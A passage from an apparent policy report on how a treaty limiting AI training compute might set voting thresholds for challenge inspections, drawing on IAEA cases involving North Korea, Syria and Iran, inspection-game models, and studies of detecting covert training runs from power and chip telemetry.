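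The main institutional penalty came in November 2023, when the conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania to the council and Russia lost its seat for the first time. The loss somewhat reduced Russia's influence and prestige but gave inspectors no access. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, and again no challenge inspection followed.

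A compute treaty that gave the largest powers permanent council seats, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes, might lack even this penalty. Its drafters should at least let the parties suspend a member that breaks the treaty.

### North Korea says no

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to contain undeclared nuclear waste. On 11 February 1993 the agency's director-general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.

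The IAEA's Board of Governors saw the photographs and on 25 February called on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

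Twenty-eight votes out of 35 would have met even a three-quarters threshold, so a different voting rule would not have helped. What North Korea could gain by refusing was a better predictor of the outcome than the voting rule. It suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two new reactors and fuel oil. The agreement postponed the inspection for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

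In this case, the United States showed satellite images to a board that included governments it did not trust, and won the vote. An accuser can sometimes reveal enough evidence to persuade a council, although it is harder to share an informant's identity than a satellite image.

Syria's nuclear case had a similar deadlock but a much closer vote. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance over a building that Israel had bombed four years earlier and that the agency believed was probably a reactor. Seventeen members voted in favour, six voted against and 11 abstained. The resolution passed with the support of fewer than half of the Board's 35 members because abstentions did not count as votes.

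Despite the finding, inspectors did not get the access they wanted while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. After his government fell in December 2024, the new one began to cooperate, and Britain praised it in a statement to the Board for taking significant steps to resolve the outstanding issues (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). Romania had gone further in 1992, when a new government invited the agency to carry out a special inspection of its predecessor's nuclear work. A government may willingly open a suspect site if the findings would embarrass only its predecessor.

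### Iran: more votes, less access

A Board vote can sometimes help inspectors get in, as the case of Iran shows. In January 2020 Iran refused inspectors access to two undeclared places. In June the Board voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate. Iran agreed in August, and inspectors had visited both places by the end of September. The vote may have added to the pressure on Iran, but the process took eight months, which would be far too long for evidence that a company can delete.

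The samples raised further questions, which Iran did not answer to the agency's satisfaction. The Board passed four more resolutions before finding Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. In that resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and giving inaccurate explanations. It also noted that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one site until 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knew where it had gone.

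The Board meets in private, so some vote counts come from diplomats. MyJoyOnline reported their count of the June 2025 vote, and DW reported that two members had not voted. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) gives the November figures. The first 2026 count is in the resolution itself, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the second is in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

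| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Iran announced a new enrichment site; Israel attacked the next day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information and access | Iran formally ended an agreement on resuming inspections |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated its demands and regretted the lack of progress | Iran gave no access to any nuclear facility that summer |
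| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Inspectors visited one undamaged power plant, but none of the bombed sites |

Support for the resolutions grew while access shrank, but a war had begun in the meantime, so the refusals cannot be attributed to the votes. Israel's attack, which the United States later joined, started on the day inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The attackers could hardly have planned it overnight in response to the Board's vote, but Iran had reason to associate inspections with air strikes. A second war began in February 2026.

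According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports that the four Western governments replied by citing the agency's director-general, who had said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

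Iran's explanation is more convincing as a reason to keep inspectors out of a bombed building than as a reason to withhold information. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, and Iran could tell it without admitting inspectors. But the strikes made verification harder. The four governments themselves complain that the agency has been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. This is a serious objection to the Protective Actions in the MIRI drafts. Bombing one data centre might stop a training run, but the host would then have a reason to close all the others to inspectors.

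#### What a different threshold would have changed

Under the test-ban treaty's proportion, the Board would have needed 21 votes. Both 2025 resolutions would have failed, and the June 2026 resolution would have passed with exactly 21. If the Board had required two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, all four resolutions would have failed. Some governments might have voted differently under a stricter rule, knowing that an abstention would count against the resolution.

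The threshold could therefore have determined whether the Board found Iran in breach. It is much less likely to have determined whether Iran admitted inspectors. A finding still gives other governments a shared basis for sanctions, but drafters of a compute treaty should not expect a lower threshold to get inspectors in.

They should also set a deadline for acting on a finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the Board repeatedly put off its mandatory report to the Security Council after June 2025 to give Iran more time. It reported the case only 15 months later. That delay may have been sensible in a dispute over old uranium traces, but a suspect in a dispute over AI training could use 15 months to train and deploy several generations of models.

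#### The same rules in 2006

In February 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour, and the Council then adopted a series of sanctions. When the Board reported Iran again in September 2026, Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Security Council as unlikely because both countries can veto it. The voting rules were the same on both occasions, but relations between the great powers had changed.

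UN sanctions on Iran returned under a rule that works like a stopping vote. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, a complaint would bring the old sanctions back automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In September 2025, a resolution to keep them lifted received four votes in favor, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing.

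The procedure worked on paper, but carrying out the sanctions still required cooperation. When the Board reported Iran a year later, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the committee responsible for the sanctions as paralysed. A compute treaty could automatically ban chip sales to an offender, but the states that make and sell chips would still have to enforce the ban.

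These cases cannot show what effect a voting rule has, because there are only a few of them and each host had its own reasons for refusing. The sample is also biased, since suspicions resolved by a telephone call or routine visit never reach a public vote. North Korea, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than their main accuser, so their cases offer little guidance on how the United States or China would respond to a demand for entry.

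### What exercises can test

Exercises let inspectors and hosts practise without anyone making a real accusation. By 2002 at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. At the workshop Tucker describes, John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented lessons from trials at British government sites.

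His most encouraging conclusion was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access if the host prepares carefully. If inspectors can enter secret military buildings without learning too much, they can probably enter a commercial data centre. The trials are weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a violator, because the British hosts were protecting legitimate secrets and a guilty host could use the same preparations to hide a violation.

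Walker also found that hosts earned the most trust when they checked an answer before giving it, and that records kept for domestic regulators often helped. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors grew suspicious and felt that it was leading them. An innocent company might therefore arouse suspicion by offering a polished tour of its data centre, and would do better to let the inspectors choose where to start.

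Inspectors had little time even in friendly trials. The 84 hours allowed for an inspection run continuously, including nights and time spent arguing over access, so Walker advised teams to visit only the areas of concern and to follow audit trails.

Getting the team there might also take longer than the treaty's deadlines suggest. The trials used teams of about ten, but Tucker's hypothetical case needed 30 inspectors for a large industrial complex. Two airlines each had ten free seats a day, so flying the team in would have taken two days. In that time the 4,000 chips could complete more than a quarter of a 10²⁴ FLOP run. The inspection also had no budget of its own, and the OPCW would have had to cut routine visits. A compute treaty organisation should have a reserve fund and access to aircraft before the first request arrives.

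The test-ban organisation has run much larger exercises. In 2008 it held one at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In late 2014 inspectors with about 150 tonnes of equipment spent five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan, which stood in for a fictional country called Maridia. Other experts played the host government and negotiated over access to places they called sensitive. The exercise gave good evidence that a team could combine many search methods in the field. It gave less evidence about how quickly a team could deploy, because the organisers had spent four years preparing and a real team would have to arrive within six days of a request.

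These exercises also left out the politics of the decision to inspect. In Tucker's invented case, opponents were assumed to lack the votes to stop the inspection. Negotiators of a compute treaty could test that stage separately by giving diplomats an incomplete intelligence summary, a denial from the host and 12 hours to decide. If many of them abstained, the negotiators could take that into account when setting the threshold.

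Governments could also try inspecting a data centre before any treaty exists. Britain held practice inspections in the late 1980s, while countries were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and used what it learned in its proposals for managed access. A data centre trial would be most informative if the host hid a small training run among its ordinary work and a team from another country had 84 hours to find it.

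## What voting and inspection models say about thresholds

Modellers can change the voting rule while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with the historical record. But they have to invent most of the inputs, so a comparison between two rules is more useful than either percentage on its own.

### Fifteen members and one request

Suppose the imaginary council of 15 has to decide whether to inspect the data centre with 4,000 chips. Four members favour an inspection. Five oppose it, including the host state, which is allowed to vote. The other six are undecided, and each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the rest.

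If approval takes eight votes, the accuser needs four of the six. They can vote in 64 equally likely ways, 22 of which include at least four yes votes, so the inspection has a 34 per cent chance of going ahead. If approval takes nine votes, the accuser needs five of the six, which happens in only seven of the 64 ways, and the chance falls to 11 per cent. Requiring one more vote cuts the accuser's chance by about two thirds, which helps explain why China and the United States bargained over four votes in 1996.

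| Rule | Chance that the inspection goes ahead | If all six undecided members vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping vote, 12 votes needed (three quarters) | 100% | It goes ahead |
| Stopping vote, 10 votes needed (two thirds) | 89% | No inspection |
| Stopping vote, 8 votes needed | 34% | No inspection |
| Approval vote, 8 votes needed | 34% | No inspection |
| Approval vote, 9 votes needed | 11% | No inspection |
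| Approval vote, 10 votes needed | Under 2% | No inspection |
| Consensus needed to approve | 0% | No inspection |

The three-quarters stopping vote, which copies the chemical weapons rule, guarantees the inspection because the opponents can gather at most 11 of the 12 votes they need. It would also guarantee the inspection if the same four members had invented the suspicion because they wanted to see the company's models. Even if all six undecided members realized this and voted with the host, the opponents would still be one vote short.

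A two-thirds stopping vote protects much better against abuse and only slightly reduces an honest accuser's chance of getting an inspection. An inspection goes ahead unless at least five of the six undecided members vote to stop it. They would do so 11 per cent of the time if they were guessing, but quite likely would if the request were plainly baseless. This is the most attractive rule in the table, but it depends on the accuser having few allies, because any six members who always vote together could force as many inspections as they liked.

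The two rules that need eight votes give the inspection the same 34 per cent chance of going ahead only because nobody abstains. If each undecided member abstains half the time, and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability, the inspection goes ahead 4 per cent of the time when eight votes are needed to approve it and 83 per cent of the time when eight are needed to stop it.

The calculation also assumes that the six vote independently. If they all depend on the same large power for trade or chips, they may vote as a bloc. A bloc that is equally likely to vote either way gives the accuser a 50 per cent chance whether approval takes eight, nine or ten votes. The stricter thresholds then give the host no extra protection, and the power that leads the bloc effectively makes the council's decision. Negotiators should therefore test a proposed threshold against likely alliances as well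 as independent voters.

### How sure the council should be

A council could wrongly inspect an innocent company or wrongly leave a guilty one alone. Let *F* be the cost of a needless inspection, *M* the cost of a missed violation, and *p* the probability that there is a violation. Inspecting risks an average loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not inspecting risks *pM*. The council should therefore inspect when

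*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a needless inspection, the council should inspect whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should inspect only when a violation is more likely than not.

This assumes that inspectors always find a violation if there is one. If they find it only 70 per cent of the time, an inspection prevents 70 per cent of the loss, and *M* in the formula becomes 0.7*M*. The council in the first example should then require a probability of about 14 per cent. Managed access can lower the threshold. If it halves the loss from a needless inspection without hiding anything relevant, a probability of about 5 per cent is enough.

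Nobody has measured *F* or *M* for an AI inspection. *F* includes leaked trade secrets and the political damage from a false accusation. *M* could range from a slightly better chatbot to the death of everyone, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. Two council members can therefore agree completely about the evidence and still vote differently. A government that puts *M* at 1,000 times *F* should want an inspection even if it thinks the probability of a violation is only 0.1 per cent, but it would do better to ask for permanent monitoring than for a vote.

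The value of *p* depends partly on who requests the inspection. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which a test can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. An accuser can make the same two errors. Suppose one suspect in 20 is cheating, and the accuser requests inspections for 80 per cent of cheaters and 10 per cent of innocent suspects. A request then raises the probability of a violation from 5 to 30 per cent. If the accuser instead requests inspections for half of innocent suspects, the probability rises only to 8 per cent.

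If the council requires a 10 per cent probability of a violation before it investigates, it should grant the careful accuser's request and refuse the careless one's. Quotas and penalties for abuse can therefore help honest accusers, because a request is more credible when a government has something to lose by making it.

#### Votes as evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet gave an argument in 1785 for trusting a group's vote. If each of 15 members independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 79 per cent of the time, and a larger group will be right more often. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right 21 per cent of the time.

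Combining Condorcet's approach with the cost rule suggests a threshold. Suppose that 5 per cent of requests concern a real violation, and that each member judges correctly 70 per cent of the time and votes accordingly. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.7/0.3, and each no vote divides them by the same ratio. If a missed violation is as bad as a needless inspection, the council should inspect when at least ten members vote yes. If a missed violation is nine times as bad, eight votes are enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, seven are.

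The best threshold changes little as the stakes rise because the calculation treats the 15 members as separate sources of evidence. On a real council, they would mostly read the same summary of the accuser's intelligence. If that summary is misleading, it will mislead all of them, and requiring ten votes instead of eight will not correct the mistake. The extra votes would then reflect how many allies the accuser has. Condorcet's argument supports giving members separate sources of information more than it supports any particular threshold.

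*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring a unanimous jury vote to convict can protect an innocent defendant less well than requiring fewer votes. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who takes this into account may conclude that the others must have seen strong evidence, and may vote to convict despite personal doubts. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict an innocent defendant whose guilt each of them doubted. In the model, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and wrongful convictions may become more likely as the jury grows.

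Some people do vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made a similar decision by majority or unanimity, some of them after a discussion. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information suggested innocence. But the groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did, so the experiment only partially supports applying the theory to a council.

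The jury result matters little for the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, because the accused government has a vote and will normally use it. It would matter more if a treaty excluded the accused from the vote and required everyone else to agree. Council members, unlike jurors, also have interests of their own. *When Consensus Acquits* finds that a unanimous verdict is less trustworthy when judges may have been captured, because captured judges agree with each other just as honest ones do when the evidence is clear. On an inspection council, fourteen votes from one alliance and its clients might be weaker evidence than eight votes from governments that rarely agree.

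### What it takes to deter cheating

The models so far treat the suspect's behaviour as fixed, but a government deciding whether to cheat may consider how the council would vote. Inspection games model this choice. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) introduces them with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging the fare cost as much on average as paying it. More frequent checks should persuade a calculating passenger to buy a ticket.

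His arms control version has the same structure. A state that breaks a treaty gains *G* if nobody catches it and loses *L* if somebody does, compared with what it would have had by complying. If the chance of being caught is *c*, it can expect (1 − *c*)*G* − *cL* from cheating. Cheating therefore does not pay when

*c* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the chance of being caught must exceed 20 per cent to deter a violation. Suppose that, under a treaty that relies on challenge inspections, another state requests an inspection for 80 per cent of violations, and inspectors who get in find the violation 70 per cent of the time. If the council lets 34 per cent of requests through, the chance of catching the violator is 0.8 × 0.34 × 0.7, or 19 per cent, just below the level needed. Under the three-quarters stopping vote, the chance is 56 per cent.

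| Rule | Chance of catching a violation | Penalty needed to deter, if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping vote, 12 votes needed | 56% | 0.8 |
| Stopping vote, 10 votes needed | 50% | 1.0 |
| Approval or stopping vote, 8 votes needed | 19% | 4.2 |
| Approval vote, 9 votes needed | 6% | 15 |
| Approval vote, 10 votes needed | Under 1% | 113 |
| Consensus needed to approve | 0% | No penalty is enough |

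The narrow failure of the eight-vote rule means little, because a request rate of 84 per cent would reverse it. The differences further down the table are much harder to dismiss. If approval takes ten votes, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain, and it is hard to imagine imposing such a penalty on a country that gains a leading AI model by cheating.

A voting rule can also fail to deter violations if governments rarely request inspections or hosts refuse them. If governments request inspections in just a fifth of real cases, only 14 per cent of violators are caught even when every request leads to an inspection. This is a more realistic worry than the choice between two thresholds for stopping an inspection, since no state has ever requested such an inspection under the chemical convention. A host may also refuse entry after the vote. If it would admit inspectors only a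 third of the time, the 56 per cent falls to 19. A treaty can fix this by penalising refusal as heavily as a proven violation, but only if the other governments are willing to impose the penalty.

Baseless inspections also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects accusations whatever it does has less reason to comply. Protecting governments from abuse therefore helps enforcement. Avenhaus adds false alarms to his model, so an honest state sometimes suffers a loss. If an honest government has a 20 per cent chance of a false finding, and a false finding means a loss of 1, it loses 0.2 on average by complying. The chance of catching a real violator must then exceed 24 per cent, instead of 20, to deter violations.

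#### Committing in advance

Avenhaus also shows why it helps to fix an inspection policy in advance. In his model with false alarms, always complying is not a stable outcome if the inspector decides separately each time whether to inspect. An inspector who was sure that everyone complied would skip inspections to save resources, and the inspected state would then gain by cheating. If the inspector announces a strict enough policy and everyone believes it, the state's best choice is to comply.

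Under an approval vote, a council must decide on each request separately. Its members may all want a reputation for strictness, but each has reasons to avoid offending the host in a particular case. A stopping vote or a quota is closer to an announced policy, because inspections go ahead by default.

A policy is harder to maintain when inspections are limited. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, while the other side counts them. Suppose there are three inspections for 12 months, and the penalty for cheating is again four times the gain. By von Stengel's formula, the probability of a visit in the first month should be about 16 per cent. This is lower than the 25 per cent that spreading the visits evenly would give, because a violator can wait and the inspector therefore has to hold some visits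 back.

If the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain. The yearly cap in the MIRI drafts should therefore exempt requests supported by the treaty's meters, so that inspections never run out.

#### Deterred is not the same as prevented

A rule that deters a government that weighs gains against losses may still do little to stop one that cheats anyway. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development while each watches for a secret advance by the other. In his example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is detected, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it.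 At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

If a successful breakout would be catastrophic, the parties will want much better odds of preventing it. In Gan's example, holding the breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times as much as either country would be willing to pay for. Gan assumed the payoffs and accepts that no evidence guides some of them, but the gap between the monitoring needed to deter a breakout and to prevent one does not depend on the exact values.

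The problem gets worse over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years, so detection has to become faster to keep deterring cheating. In the example, the agreement can last almost 19 months if a country responds as soon as it finds cheating, but about 11 months if the response takes two months to carry out. A two-month debate in the council would shorten the agreement by the same amount. The treaty's drafters should therefore have the council review its deadlines every year, even if they don't change the voting threshold.

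### Inspections that reveal too much

A country may prefer no treaty to one that would catch every violation if inspectors would also learn too much about other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this trade-off between transparency and security. In the model, one state may secretly arm, and another may monitor it. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a war or an arms race.

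An agreement then needs enough openness to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second state takes advantage of it. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the first state can safely allow, no level of inspection makes a deal possible. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, even with a very strong temptation to cheat.

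Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's motive was fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. The inspections could therefore never reassure the American government, which invaded in 2003. A treaty rule that automatically punishes refusal would have treated Iraq as guilty. Such a rule is still worth having, but it is much fairer if the host can first offer another way to answer the suspicion.

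The great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its own forces were. The most successful agreement limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage. This is another reason to limit the number of very large data centres instead of what their chips compute.

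Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off is worst when a banned activity closely resembles a permitted one and takes place near other secrets. AI training in a commercial data centre meets both conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It presents a narrower agreement to prevent superintelligence as more promising, and argues that the trade-off need not be ideal for such an agreement.

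In this model, a lower voting threshold improves detection by allowing more inspections, but each inspection also reveals information about the host. A government has good reason to demand a threshold of ten votes out of 15, or a veto, if inspectors can copy a company's models. When inspectors can learn only whether the chips carried out a prohibited run, the same government can accept a rule that lets inspections proceed unless members vote to stop them.

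### Dividing the votes

In all these calculations, each member has one vote. The United States and China may want more than one vote each, and states with few chips will ask them to justify it.

| Arrangement | Who can block an inspection | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, 8 needed to approve | Any 8 of the 15 members | Large AI powers, which smaller states could outvote |
| Permanent seats without a veto | Any 8 members, with the large powers always present | States that must compete for the other seats |
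| Permanent seats with a veto | Any one permanent member | Everyone else, particularly after a permanent member blocks its own inspection |
| Votes in proportion to compute | The largest owners of chips, alone or with a few others | States with few chips but much to fear from AI |
| Double majority to approve | A majority's worth of opponents overall, or a few large powers | Smaller states, and accusers who win the overall vote |
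| Equal votes with recusal | Much the same groups as before, without the accused | Large powers that want a say in their own cases |

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The British scientist Lionel Penrose and the American lawyer John Banzhaf independently proposed measuring influence by how often a member's vote would change the result if the others voted at random. With equal votes, each of the 15 members would be decisive 21 per cent of the time at a threshold of eight, but only 2 per cent at a threshold of 12. A high threshold makes it easier to block a decision but gives each member less chance of bringing one about.

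In the running case, the inspection goes ahead under the three-quarters stopping vote whatever the six undecided members do, so they might have little reason to attend. Under the two-thirds stopping vote they can still affect the outcome, which is another argument for it.

#### Votes by compute

Under weighted voting, a country's influence can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose one country has half the world's AI chips and receives 50 of 100 votes, a second receives 24, and the other 13 receive two each. If an inspection needs 51 votes, the first country can block it alone or approve it with the help of any one other member. The second country, with 24 votes, then has no more influence than a country with two.

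The threshold can also give a country a veto that the treaty does not explicitly grant. If the two largest countries have 40 and 34 votes and the 13 smaller states have two each, neither large country can block an inspection alone under a simple majority, but either can if the threshold is two thirds, or 67 votes. Under both rules, the smaller states cannot block an inspection that the two large countries support, even if they vote together.

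Weighting votes by compute would give the most say to the countries with the most chips, which have the most to inspect and the most to lose. It might also encourage governments to declare their chips, because hidden ones would earn no votes. But, like a technology test for council seats, it would reward countries for building more data centres. Countries without an AI industry would have little say over a danger they share, and they would be the most likely to call the arrangement illegitimate.

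#### Double majorities

A double majority requires support from two groups at once. For example, an inspection might need votes from eight of the 15 members, including three of the five with the most AI chips. Suppose two of those five favour the inspection, two oppose it and one is undecided. The inspection then needs the undecided country's vote and at least three of the other five undecided votes. Its chance of approval is 25 per cent, down from 34 per cent under the eight-vote rule alone. A double majority also lets any three of the five block an inspection that the other 12 members want.

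The United States and China might accept this more readily than equal votes, and it is less extreme than giving each a veto. Its weakness is that the large powers are the most likely suspects. If two of them are allies of a third, the rule gives extra protection to the group that most needs inspecting.

Drafters could reverse the double majority so that stopping an inspection requires a majority in both groups. An inspection would go ahead unless at least three of the five large powers and six of the ten other members voted against it. With the same split, an honest request would succeed 75 per cent of the time, and the undecided members could help stop a baseless request if they all recognised it as baseless. Neither group could shield a suspect alone. The large powers would like this rule less, but it would still guarantee them a separate vote.

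#### Whether the accused should vote

Recusal rests on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. On a council of 15 it makes little difference, provided the threshold changes with the number of voters. Excluding both the accuser and the host leaves three members in favour, four against and six undecided. If the threshold falls to seven, a majority of the remaining 13, the chance of approval is still 34 per cent. If the drafters leave it at eight, the chance falls to 11 per cent, which mainly hurts the accuser even though the rule was meant to be fair.

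Under consensus or on a council of two, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, adding recusal would mean renegotiating the whole bargain. A large council should exclude the host from voting, because the change has few drawbacks and makes the result easier for others to accept. The host should still be allowed to speak, since it may be able to explain the evidence. Excluding the accuser effectively is harder, because a government can pass its intelligence to an ally, let the ally file the request and keep its own vote. The treaty could bar every state that supplied evidence from voting, but that would discourage governments from sharing what they know.

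The state that hosts a data centre may not be the one with the most at stake. If an American company trained a prohibited model on chips in another country, a rule that excluded only the host would let the United States vote on whether to investigate. The rule should also exclude the state where the company has its headquarters.

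## Technical studies: what evidence a council would have, and how soon

To weigh a needless inspection against a missed violation, a council needs some idea of how likely a violation is. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give the first error rates for a few kinds of evidence about how companies use AI chips, but most methods for gathering this evidence are still designs or laboratory experiments. Baker and colleagues' survey of these methods covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the suspected run would use 4,000 chips for about a week.

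### What could raise a suspicion

Chip records are the easiest evidence to share, because they come from factories, sellers and owners' declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. A gap in the records shows that chips are unaccounted for, but not where they are or what they are computing, and the cause may be a clerical error or a scrapped chip. Even a register that was right about 99.9 per cent of chips would have errors for about 20,000 of them, five times the number in the running case.

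Satellite images can reveal a large data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The limit is based on one study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample, so it would probably have missed a site with 4,000 undeclared chips too. Electricity records have a similar limit, and a cryptocurrency mine can draw power as steadily as a data centre.

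An engineer who works on the run could report what the chips are computing, which satellites cannot detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. An informant may also be malicious or mistake permitted work for a prohibited run. If the run lasts a week, an engineer has only a few days to notice the violation, decide to take the risk and find someone to tell.

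Intercepted messages and other intelligence may be the only evidence about a hidden site, but they are the hardest evidence to show to a council. At a declared site, a private tip could lead the secretariat to unusual readings on the site's own monitors, and the council could base its vote on those readings instead of the intelligence.

### What monitors at the site could add

During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces no such rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the building's power supply could detect the rhythm even when it drifts. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, and gave a false alarm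 in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a large run. The meter needs only two readings a second, and the company would not control it.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent error rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over 24 hours, which cut the false-alarm rate to roughly 0.1 per cent. Against the best disguise they found, the combined test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Restarting this test every day at 300 honest data centres would still produce about 110 false alarms a year. The AI drafts allow only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so after an alarm the staff should first check other records.

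In a trial with a very small model, disguised training took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, the 4,000 chips would need two weeks instead of one, which would give a slow council more time. But the detection tests used only simulated power readings, and other machinery with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

Measurements on real chips are also encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. From five seconds of readings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and their improved detector caught at least 98 per cent of disguised training once they added a special rule for the hardest case.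 Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware to fit such a probe, and a test on one chip is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine chip models. They wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, and caught only 43 to 87 per cent of the disguised training runs that were hardest to detect.

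Suppose a council applied this test once to 1,000 data centres, ten of which were secretly training models. It would flag nearly all ten, along with about 30 innocent ones, so a flagged site would have a 25 per cent chance of being in violation. If the ten used a disguise that cut detection to 43 per cent, that chance would fall to 12 per cent. Both chances are high enough to justify an inspection if a missed violation is nine times as bad as a needless inspection, but not if the two mistakes are equally bad. A company that controlled the reporting software could also send false readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware.

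#### How much computing took place

Measuring the amount of computing is harder than recognising training, because the energy an operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared work a power record could leave room for. Let *D* be the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* the most and least energy that each could plausibly have used, and *S* the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. If a hidden operation needs at least *c* units of energy, then

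hidden operations ≤ ((*a* − *b*) × *D* + *S*) / *c*.

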